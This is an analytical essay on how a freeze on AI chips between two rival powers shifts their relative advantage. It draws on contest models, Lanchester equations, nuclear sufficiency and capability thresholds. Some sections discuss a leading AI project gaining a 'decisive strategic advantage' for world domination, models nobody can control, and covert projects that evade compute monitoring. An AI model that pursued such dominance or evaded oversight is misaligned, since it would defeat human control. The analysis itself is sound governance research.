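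A formula written as a difference can still depend only on the ratio. In *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) derive a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the logarithms of the two sides' efforts. That difference equals the logarithm of their ratio, so multiplying both efforts by the same number doesn't change the chance of winning. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages also point out that if scaling doesn't matter, neither does the choice of units. Units do matter in Hirshleifer's difference form, because its sensitivity k is a value per unit. In current-year units, the gap stays at 9, so the larger side's chance stays at 71%. Anyone who uses Hirshleifer's formula to show that a freeze hurts the smaller side therefore has to justify measuring in base-date units.

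Defenders of the ratio form must also account for the parts of real contests that algorithms don't multiply. Jia and colleagues mention a version that adds a fixed amount to each side's strength, and another that allows a draw. In the table, the fixed amount is 9 units of conventional force for each side, and the draw term gives a 50% chance of stalemate on the first day.

| Common gain | Larger side wins, ratio form | With 9 units of conventional force each | With a possible stalemate |
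|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 66% | 45% |
| 3 | 91% | 76% | 68% |
| 9 | 91% | 85% | 82% |
| 27 | 91% | 89% | 88% |

In both variants, the larger side's position improves even though the compute ratio stays at 10. The two sides' conventional forces were equal, and they count for less as AI becomes more powerful. A stalemate also becomes less likely when both sides have more to fight with. This is probably the best argument available to the smaller side's official, since it doesn't require the difference form.

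### What games show

Board games allow a fairly clean test, because researchers can give two players any amounts of compute and have them play thousands of matches. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of a board. The agents learned by playing against themselves, using a method called AlphaZero. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training and had each pair of snapshots play 1,024 matches.

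Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points of Elo, the chess rating system. A given difference in Elo points always means the same chance of winning, so a player with ten times its opponent's compute had about the same chance whether both were weak or strong. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time, which is the ratio form with an exponent of 1.

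Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with about 2,000 agents in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They found an exponent of 0.55 in both and calculated that Jones's data for Hex imply about 1.3. They don't know why the exponent for Hex is so much higher. If one player has ten times the compute of the other, exponents of 0.55, 1 and 1.3 give it a 78%, 91% and 95% chance of winning. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Jones's slope was the same on every size of board, and Fogelson and colleagues cite similar results for historical chess and Go programs. The size of the advantage depends on the game, but in all of these games, multiplying both players' compute by the same factor leaves their chances unchanged over a wide range.

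Jones describes a toy model that suggests why. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If the larger side draws 10 of the 11 numbers, its chance of winning is 10 in 11. If both sides draw three times as many, the larger side has 30 of the 33 numbers, and its chance of winning is the same.

The pattern stops holding near perfect play, where more compute can't improve a player. Suppose 100 units were enough to play perfectly in the running example. The larger side would reach that level after 2.1 years and would still win 91% of the time. A year later the smaller side would have 30 units and the larger side's chance of winning would fall to 77%. After another 13 months the two would be evenly matched. Neither formula predicts this. War as a whole probably has no perfect strategy within reach, but narrower tasks within it might.

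In the main experiments, both players had the same amount of compute for choosing their moves. Jones found separately that ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the compute used during play. A side with ten times the chips could have ten times as much of both. At that exchange rate, this would be like having 70 times the training compute, which gives a 99% chance of winning if the exponent is 1. So a chip ratio of 10 may act like a much larger ratio, although the result would still not depend on how far algorithms had advanced.

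### What battles and fleets show

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published equations for the losses of two armies during the First World War. Hwang sets out both versions. In the square law, every fighter can fire at any opponent, so each side loses strength in proportion to the number of enemies:

dx/dt = −κy and dy/dt = −φx,

where x and y are the surviving forces and κ and φ measure how effective each side's opponents are. In the linear law, fighters first have to find hidden opponents, as in guerrilla warfare, and losses are proportional to x times y.

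If the two sides are equally effective, x² − y² stays constant under the square law, and the winner of a fight to the finish has √(C₁² − C₂²) units left. Under the linear law, x − y stays constant, so the winner has C₁ − C₂ left.

| Common gain | Square law: survivors | Share of the winner's force | Linear law: survivors | Share of the winner's force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.95 | 99.5% | 9 | 90% |
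| 3 | 29.8 | 99.5% | 27 | 90% |
| 9 | 89.5 | 99.5% | 81 | 90% |

Each official can thus cite a number from the same battle. The share of the winner's force that survives depends on the ratio between the two sides, and the number of survivors depends on the difference (between the squares, under the square law). The number matters for occupying a territory of fixed size, but the share is a better guide if the next opponent has also become nine times as strong. The winner's losses also grow, from 1 unit to 3 to 9 under the linear law, so a government that fears absolute losses would have more reason every year to avoid fighting the smaller side.

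Lanchester's equations leave out luck, and Hirshleifer treats them as the ratio form with an infinitely large exponent. Hwang thinks this could be misleading, because the equations approximate a random process and do so well only when the armies are large and unevenly matched. Suppose each exchange of fire eliminates one unit, and a coin toss decides which side loses it. With a two-to-one advantage, the larger side wins 75% of the time when two units face one, 86% when six face three, and 96% when eighteen face nine.

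The ratio is 2 in all three cases, but the larger side wins more reliably when there are more exchanges, because luck averages out. Jones's toy model behaves differently because its outcome depends on the single best draw. So whether an AI contest is more like a search for the best idea or a long series of skirmishes could matter more than the analyst's choice of formula.

Historical battles haven't settled the question. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, report that Hwang found that the ratio form fits seventeenth-century European wars. The main data set for the Second World War records only the ratio of combat power, so nobody can use it to test the difference form. Other advantages may also outweigh numbers. In one analysis, raising an attacker's force ratio by 1 added about 5 percentage points to its chance of success, while better leadership added 45, but the historians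 who rated leadership already knew who had won. The games are better evidence about a freeze because they compare the same ratio at very different scales.

Naval planners between the world wars argued explicitly about a ratio. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed limiting Japan to 60% of American battleship tonnage, while Japan's naval planners wanted 70%. They reasoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. A 70% limit would give the United States 1.43 times Japan's strength, slightly too little, while a 60% limit would give it 1.67 times, which was enough. By Lanchester's square law, the American fleet would have 71% of its strength left after a fight to the finish under the 70% limit and 80% under the 60% limit.

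The planners' rule compared the fleets by ratio, so it would have given the same answer for fleets three times the size. It also depended on distance. Japan accepted 60% once the United States and Britain had agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder. The compromise lasted little more than a decade. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, and that December it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. This history is evidence of how planners thought, but the 70% rule was never tested in the battle it was meant for.

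### What an AI advantage resembles

The case for the ratio form is clearest when the two sides compete in research. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms pay for parallel trials and the firm with the best idea wins a patent. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the trials, which is the ratio form with an exponent of 1. Copies of an AI model searching for a weapon design or a flaw in a cipher would fit this model if only the best result counted. But the model assumes that trials are independent, and a million copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are equivalent to fewer than a million separate attempts. And if many small results add up, luck averages out as the number of copies grows, which increasingly favours the larger side.

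Jia and colleagues give a ratio form for attack against defence that weights each side's effort differently. If the smaller side is defending and its effort counts ten times as much, the contest is even, and progress that helps both sides equally keeps it even. But progress may not help attackers and defenders equally, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that attackers' and defenders' abilities need not lie on the same scale. Suppose attack improves threefold a year and defence twofold. Any attacker's odds would then improve by half each year. The smaller side, attacking at odds of 10 to 1 against, would reach even odds in 5.7 years. The larger side's odds when attacking would improve at the same rate, so both countries would be less secure even though the compute ratio hadn't changed.

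If economic output rises as a power of effective compute, the ratio of the two economies stays constant, the absolute gap grows and both countries get richer. Output isn't a contest in itself, but countries compete for customers and can spend their income on weapons. Competition for customers divides a market into shares, which fits the ratio form. If governments buy weapons at the same prices, the ratio of their forces is constant too. But output also depends on workers, factories and energy, which the freeze doesn't restrict, so the earlier calculation with conventional forces may be the closer analogy. A country with a strong industrial base and few chips would lose ground as AI came to account for more of the economy.

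Some prizes, such as a contract for the best model, go entirely to whoever is ahead. Jia and colleagues treat this as the ratio form with an infinite exponent. The larger side always wins, whether its lead is 1% or ten to one. Fogelson and colleagues add that the leader can keep winning such prizes even when the models have become almost equal on the underlying metric. Shared progress doesn't hurt the smaller side here, but only because that side was already winning nothing. This holds only if there is a single prize and luck plays no part. If there were ten prizes and the larger side spread its chips evenly across them, the smaller side could match it on any one by putting all its chips there.

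### Relative gains

Political scientists had a closely related argument around 1990. They wanted to know whether two states would cooperate if both gained but one gained more. Joseph Grieco's 1988 answer was that states often refuse. Grieco wrote a state's utility as

U = V − s(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and s is its sensitivity to the gap. This is a difference formula. If each side's payoff is its effective compute, the smaller side's utility under a freeze is A × (1 − 9s), where A is the efficiency multiplier. With s above 1/9, the smaller side is worse off every time algorithms improve, even though it can do more than before.

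Grieco's concern gives the smaller side a good reason to refuse a freeze only if that side expects to narrow the ratio by building chips of its own. Without a freeze, both sides might keep buying chips at the same rate, with effective compute growing about 11-fold a year instead of threefold. The same formula then applies with a larger A, so a side with s above 1/9 should prefer the freeze.

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states. With several, a state that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others. A freeze between two dominant AI powers is close to Snidal's worst case. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states care about gaps because a rival might turn its gains into military force. Unequal gains are dangerous if the expected losses from war are low enough to make fighting a real option,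 but states can accept them if those losses would be very high. On Powell's view, s has no fixed value, and a negotiator needs to know what the larger side could do with its extra effective compute.

### When the weaker side has reason to act early

If the smaller side's chances fall each year, it may prefer a confrontation now to a worse one later. James Fearon argued in 1995, in Hwang's summary, that rational leaders can fail to reach a settlement that would benefit both sides because of commitment problems or private information. The commitment problem here is that the larger side may sincerely promise to treat its rival well, but in two years it will be strong enough to break the promise. Powell later emphasised that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

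A small model shows how large the shift has to be. Two sides divide an income worth 1 a year. In a war, the winner takes all future income, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. The smaller side's chance of winning is p₀ this year and p₁ next year, and it values next year's income at δ = 0.9 of this year's. The most its rival can credibly offer is the whole of this year's income. The smaller side then prefers to fight now if

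(p₀ − δp₁) × (1 − d) > 1 − δ.

The last row of the table applies the same condition to the larger side in the perfect-play example, in the year after that side reaches the ceiling.

| Situation | Who might act early | Chance now | Chance in a year | Acts now if war destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | Smaller side | 9% | 9% | Never acts |
| Ratio form with conventional forces | Smaller side | 34% | 24% | 25% |
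| Difference form | Smaller side | 29% | 6% | 57% |
| Difference form, no freeze | Smaller side | 29% | 0.004% | 65% |
| Ceiling on ability | Larger side | 91% | 77% | 54% |

Shared progress creates a strong new motive to act early if advantage follows the difference, but none if it follows the plain ratio. A freeze doesn't cause this motive, which is stronger in a race at the same ratio. Where ability has a ceiling, the larger side is the one with a reason to hurry, because its rival is catching up.

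There are good reasons to think war is less likely than the alarming rows suggest. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than 57% of what they were fighting over, which would be enough to deter the smaller side in this model. The smaller side might instead sabotage data centres, steal a model or leave the agreement while doing so still helped. Those options would do less damage than war, but they would gain it less. Frozen chips might slow research. If efficiency rose only 2.1-fold in the first year, the 57% threshold would fall to about 41%, making war easier to deter. The larger side could also hand over something it couldn't easily take back, such as chips, instead of making a promise.

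Better algorithms can also undermine peace between equals. In Hirshleifer's difference-form example, two sides choose how much to spend on a contest. With k = 0.04, neither side spends anything if the prize is worth 100 or less. If new methods triple what each unit of spending achieves, k effectively becomes 0.12, and peace holds only for prizes worth up to 33. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* similarly concludes that advances in weaponry often drive conflict and less often resolve it. In the ratio form the multiplier cancels, so each side's incentive to spend is unchanged. But that incentive never disappears, because when neither side is spending, the first to spend even a tiny amount goes from an equal share to certain victory.

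How much a side gains by cheating on a freeze also depends on which form holds. Under the ratio form, a smaller side that secretly doubles its stock from 1 unit to 2 raises its chance from 9% to 17%, whatever the year. Under the difference form, the extra unit adds about 2 percentage points at the start of the freeze or one year in, but almost nothing after two years. By then, the smaller side would need 9 units of chips to get back to its original 29%, nearly as many as its rival has.

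## How to account for thresholds

Some purposes require only that a side reach a fixed level of capability, so neither the ratio nor the absolute gap matters. For example, a government might want a model that can reliably find the flaws in its power stations' existing software, and care little about any capability beyond that. A negotiator then needs to know when each side will reach that level, and whether anyone outside the agreement will.

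### When each side crosses

A side that starts with effective compute C reaches a threshold T after

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

years, where g is the yearly multiplier. Suppose the threshold is 30 in base-date units. The larger side starts with 10 and needs a threefold gain, which takes one year. The smaller side starts with 1 and needs a 30-fold gain, which takes 3.401 / 1.099, or about 3.1 years. T cancels when we subtract one date from the other, so the interval between the crossings equals the lead time.

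| Threshold | Larger side crosses | Smaller side crosses | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Before the freeze | 1.5 years | Already under way |
| 30 | 1.0 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |

The complications from earlier sections also affect when each side crosses a threshold. If the smaller side gets every new method seven months late, it crosses seven months later than it otherwise would. If frozen chips slow research so much that efficiency rises by a constant amount each year, the larger side reaches 30 after 1.8 years and the smaller side after 26 years. The interval between the two crossings then depends heavily on where the threshold is.

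The formula also assumes that a side needs all 30 units at once, as it would to run many copies. To train a single model, the smaller side can instead run its chips for ten times as long. If the larger side needed a month to train the decisive model and both sides started on the same day, the interval would be nine months instead of 2.1 years.

### When enough is enough

Once both sides have reached a sufficiency threshold, having more adds little. The standard example is assured retaliation, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. In the 1960s, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked how many warheads that took. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked on the answer in the Pentagon, published the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

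| One-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

By the late 1960s, McNamara's standard was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Four hundred warheads would more than meet that standard, and doubling the number would destroy only one more percentage point of industry. In 1967 McNamara said the United States led the Soviet Union by at least three or four to one in deliverable warheads, and that this was more than it needed.

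Critics thought numbers above the threshold still mattered. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first limits on Soviet and American missiles, argued in 1976 that the Soviet Union might destroy most American land-based missiles and keep enough in reserve to threaten American cities. An American president might then give in, because retaliating would invite the destruction of those cities. Nitze therefore judged the balance by how the two arsenals would compare after the first exchange.

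The evidence from real crises is mixed. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig examined 52 cases of one state facing another in a nuclear crisis and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to get its way. The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at more than 200 coercive threats and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Kroenig's sample is small and includes several cases from the same crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly test whether having nuclear weapons helps, not whether having more of them does. Sufficiency seems a safer assumption for deterring an all-out attack than for bargaining.

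For AI, much depends on whether the rival can move the threshold. Finding the flaws in a power station's old software is a fixed task. If it takes 30 units, the smaller side can do it after 3.1 years. The larger side has 300 units by then, but the gap of 270 makes no difference to this task. Suppose instead that the smaller side needs a fifth of its rival's effective compute to keep its networks secure. This threshold is defined relative to the rival, so it is a ratio. The smaller side never reaches it, because it has a tenth of its rival's effective compute and a common multiplier doesn't change that share.

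The retaliation threshold is partly of this sort. If the larger side's AI became so good at finding missile launchers that only half as many would survive an attack, the smaller side would need twice as many launchers to be as safe as before.

### When being first is the prize

With a first-mover threshold, the advantage is the time between the first power's crossing and the second's. The best-known version is the "decisive strategic advantage", which Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a project's lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether the leading project gets one depends largely on how far behind the next project is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A lead of a few months is enough if that transition takes a few days, but if it takes decades, several projects will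 probably go through it together.

Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and begins when a side reaches 30 units. If both sides were still buying chips, the smaller side would be just under a year behind, and would begin its own takeoff shortly before its rival finished. Under a freeze, the larger side would finish 13 months before the smaller side began. (Fixed chips would probably slow the takeoff too, which would narrow the difference.)

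Real leads may be shorter than the running example's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Without new chips, those leads would stretch to between 13 and 26 months.

Several people have disputed that a lead of this size could be decisive. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that innovations come from many places and spread, so no single project gets far ahead of the rest. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that slightly weaker systems would arrive first and would already have transformed the economy. A follower would then have a system nearly as good as the leader's, and there would be no sharp threshold.

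Another objection is that the United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did, about twice the interval in the running example, and didn't end up dominating the world. Part of the reason was restraint, but the United States also produced bombs too slowly to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. It had nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. A leader in AI would also have to turn software into physical power, and disarm a nuclear rival, before the rival caught up. Two years seems short for that unless AI greatly speeds up building as well as planning.

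A deal that holds back dangerous methods can make this threshold more dangerous if the deal later collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues this about Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, software progress pauses from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last two weeks. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and a defector could adopt these almost at once.

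A chip freeze prevents a build-up of hardware, but unused algorithmic methods can still build up. Suppose both sides in the running example hold back three years of algorithmic progress and then the agreement collapses. The larger side jumps from 10 units to 270 and immediately passes the threshold of 30, while the smaller side jumps from 1 to 27 and falls just short.

### When any crossing is the harm

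Crossing a danger threshold is harmful whoever does it, for example by training a model that nobody can control. Only the date of the first crossing matters, and the larger side crosses first, after one year. Halving the larger side's stock would delay that date by about seven and a half months, while halving the smaller side's stock would not change it.

Governments can't observe the dangerous level directly, so most proposals limit the compute in a training run instead. Algorithmic progress weakens such a limit. Suppose that on the day of signing, a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and the agreement permits 10²⁴. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses this limit of 10²⁴, chosen partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. The buffer here is a factor of 100. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by g each year, the buffer lasts ln 100 / ln g years.

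| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The sixfold rate is the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The sixtyfold rate is MIRI's and applies to levels that someone had already reached. Before anyone has built a dangerous model, there is nothing to copy or distil, so 1.1 years is probably too pessimistic for the first crossing of the threshold. It is a better guide to how quickly others would follow.

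Developers can also get more out of a permitted run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists letting a finished model reason for longer, distilling a stronger model, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. If these together were worth a factor of ten, they would use up half the buffer and cut the 4.2 years to 2.1.

Governments can keep lowering the limit in monitored data centres, but, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*, clusters too small for anyone to monitor eventually become large enough to train a dangerous model. In the end, someone could train one on a single consumer graphics card, and limits on compute would then probably be useless. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in about ten and a half years one chip could complete a training run that takes 100,000 chips today, in the same amount of time.

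Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research as well. Chip limits are a poor substitute, since Barnett's earlier catalogue of innovations suggests that only very tight compute caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is more feasible while relatively few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments may keep inspectors out of classified programmes. Interviews would also be far less useful if AI systems did the research themselves.

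### Why a fixed ratio gives no protection

Better algorithms also multiply the stocks of chips that inspectors have missed. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the running example, the missing 1.5% of the combined 11 units is 0.165 units. If one group held all of it, the larger side would have 61 times as much from the first day on, but the group would still reach the threshold of 30 after 4.7 years. Splitting the hidden chips equally among ten groups would delay this by 2.1 years, unless the groups learned to train one model across all their sites.

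Rodriguez and Cox, in podcast notes on Plan A, report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is a good answer to the fear that a hidden project might overtake everyone and win a first-mover prize. But a slower project might still reach a danger threshold, since the threshold is a fixed level. It would help if the open projects could use their lead to build defences before then, but some dangers may have no adequate defence.

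Plan A tries to limit the problem by letting compute grow while restricting algorithms. *additional research for plan a*, which discusses the research behind the plan, says this is because algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not. A chip freeze does the opposite by stopping compute growth while allowing algorithms to keep improving, and hidden projects can copy those improvements.

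Monitoring therefore has to reach smaller clusters every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett notes that even if the great majority of chips stay in a few large data centres, the absolute number elsewhere can grow until it is enough for one large training run.

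### How little compute a frontier model needs

New evidence on the size of that run appeared in December 2026. After OpenAI published its loss curve, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote in the same post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably less.

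This was a surprise, partly because Anthropic had said, according to Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ operations and that future models would be much bigger. It also matters for existing law because, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 points out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models.

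The claim covers most, but not necessarily all, of Anthropic's released models, and it does not cover the stronger models that Anthropic keeps for internal use. It includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But it leaves out the experiments through which Anthropic learned to train each model with so little compute. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kaplan also forecasts that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations.

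One reader, backslashN, called the news really bad for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A would make algorithmic progress public, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit it, and backslashN wondered whether dangerous training on unmonitored clusters was already close. Another reader inferred that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers had thought, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

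Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, replied that the statement was compatible with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5 and thought that newer methods might cut this to about a third. Matching that model would then still take about 10²⁶ operations, and what this means for an agreement would depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

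Even 10²⁶ operations is a small amount of compute for a state to hide. At the chip speed used earlier, such a run would take about four months on 10,000 H100s, or 0.05% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But a covert project would also need Anthropic's methods, most of which Anthropic doesn't publish. The readers' worry is therefore strongest for a deal that makes algorithms public, or for a state that has stolen them.

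### How the kind of threshold changes the verdict

Under a freeze, each power takes 2.2 times as long to reach a given threshold as it would in a race where effective compute grows 11-fold a year. Whether that delay is good depends on which power is delayed and which threshold it is approaching. The table uses a threshold of 30.

| Kind of threshold | What to look at | In a race | Under a freeze | Who benefits from the freeze |
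|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | When the smaller side crosses | 17 months | 3.1 years | The larger side, until then |
| First-mover | Interval between the crossings | 11.5 months | 2.1 years | The larger side |
| Danger | First crossing by anyone | 5.5 months | 1 year | Everyone |

The smaller side might therefore reasonably refuse a freeze because of a first-mover threshold but accept it because of a danger threshold. The larger side has less of a conflict, but it can't expect its rival to believe that only the danger matters. A capability can also belong in more than one row. For example, AI that automates AI research could give its owner a decisive lead, and it could also be a system that nobody manages to control.

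### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Barnett warns that there may be no visible point of no return. Nobody knows exactly how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. A negotiator can still work with a range. Suppose a danger threshold lies somewhere between 10 and 10,000 units, and is equally likely to fall within each of the three factors of ten in that range. At threefold annual growth, the larger side covers 0.48 factors of ten a year, so it has a 16% chance of crossing the threshold in the first year and a 48% chance of crossing it within three. In a race at 11-fold annual growth, the chances are 35% and 100%.

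A freeze thus cuts the risk in the first year by more than half, but the remaining risk is large and keeps accumulating. The smaller side adds no risk in this calculation, because it only passes through levels that the larger side has already found to be safe. If safety also depended on how carefully each side handled its models, every new owner would add risk, including the hidden group that arrives years later.

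The same approach works for the buffer under a training limit. If the estimate of 10²⁶ operations could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, a limit of 10²⁴ lasts between 2.1 and 6.3 years at threefold progress, and between 7 and 20 months at sixtyfold. For a danger threshold, the planner should use the early end of the range, since being late is much worse than being early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the power to revise limits quickly, which makes it less harmful to set the first limit too high or too low.

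However, if the true threshold is much higher than the estimate, or doesn't exist, imposing a strict limit early prevents useful models without any benefit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. To address this, Barnett proposes starting with measures that do little harm if the danger turns out to be distant, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few countries and requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

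Barnett also rates how hard each loss of control would be to undo, which suggests an order for these measures. A government that refuses inspections can admit inspectors later. Chips that have spread to thousands of small owners would be hard to recover, so tracking chips is more urgent. A published algorithm or a released dangerous model would be almost impossible to take back, so a government that is unsure where the threshold lies should be most cautious about those.

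## How to choose the terms of a freeze

A freeze can limit chips, training runs, research or capability, and each choice leaves the two powers in a different position. The table follows the running example for three years under each term. It assumes both sides comply and neither adds chips unless the term calls for it. The training limit is one unit-year, the most the smaller side's whole stock can do in a year. The capability limit is the level the larger side's 10 units can reach on the first day. The last column shows when someone first reaches 30 units, the threshold used in the previous section.

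| Term | Ratio | Absolute gap | Highest level | Someone reaches 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathered stocks | 10 | 243 | 270 | 1 year |
| Equal stocks of 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 27 | 3.1 years |
| Equal stocks of 10 units | 1 | 0 | 270 | 1 year |
| Negotiated ratio (stocks of 5 and 1) | 5 | 108 | 135 | 1.6 years |
| One training limit: largest run | 1 | 0 | 27 | 3.1 years |
| One training limit: running models and experiments | 10 | 243 | 270 | 1 year |
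| Indexed ceiling: both stocks fall to a third each year | 10 | 9 | 10 | Never |
| Indexed ceiling: one falling ceiling for both sides | 1 | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Ban on capability research | 10 | 9 | 10 | Never |
| Capability limit: best model | 1 | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Capability limit: running models and experiments | 10 | 243 | 270 | 1 year |

Limits on training and capability take up two rows each because they restrict individual models, not the other uses of a side's chips.

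A fixed limit on chips only delays the day someone reaches the threshold of 30. To keep everyone below it, an agreement has to stop the algorithmic multiplier from growing, offset its growth, or limit capability directly. All three are much harder to verify than a chip count.

### Limits on chip stocks

Grandfathering is the easiest term for inspectors to verify, because they have to count chips in a standard unit on an agreed date but don't have to measure the multiplier. It preserves the present ratio, so it suits a side that is content with that ratio, which the smaller side probably isn't. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, to encourage a mutual deal.

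Such a threat could be persuasive. Suppose the larger side cut off its rival's supply of new chips while its own stock grew 3.75-fold a year, the combined rate for hardware and investment cited earlier. After three years the ratio would be 527 instead of 10, so a smaller side that believed the threat should prefer the freeze. But the freeze would still leave it permanently second, and a side that expects to fall so far behind has more reason to act early. An end date, or a ratio that narrows on a schedule, would address the objection to permanence more directly.

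A negotiated ratio is the obvious compromise, but the sides also have to agree on how to reach it. There are at least three ways to get from 10 to 1 to 5 to 1:

| Method | Stocks | Gap after three years | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger side scraps 5 units | 5 and 1 | 108 | 135 |
| Smaller side builds 1 unit | 10 and 2 | 216 | 270 |
| Larger side hands over 0.83 units | 9.17 and 1.83 | 198 | 248 |

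If advantage follows the ratio, all three options are equivalent, and each raises the smaller side's chance from 9% to 17%. If advantage follows the difference, or if a danger threshold lies ahead, scrapping is clearly better for the smaller side. Handing over chips takes only 8% of the larger side's stock and would be hard to reverse.

Equal stocks would end the argument about second place, but the larger side is unlikely to give up chips it has already bought. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the five largest American owners' 14 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $440 billion, and scrapping nine-tenths of them would destroy about $390 billion. That is an upper-end figure, since many of the chips are old. The larger side could also object on strategic grounds, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United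 States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and describes chips as the most important ingredient.

Scher and colleagues reply that great powers have scrapped expensive assets before. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required its parties to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. These precedents are weaker than they seem because the warships and warheads belonged to governments and earned no revenue, while AI chips mostly belong to companies that make money from them. If the US government seized the chips, it would have to compensate their owners.

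*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, opposes any binding limit on the ground that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's capability, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. R Street points out that when Japan left the naval treaties, its former partners had fleets designed around limits Japan no longer recognised. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

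Chips are a fairly good equivalent of tonnage. Scher and colleagues think data centres with over 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But existing stocks are already in dispute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its cooling, that is over a million chips. The median smuggling estimate is much lower, at 660,000, but it runs only to the end of 2025.

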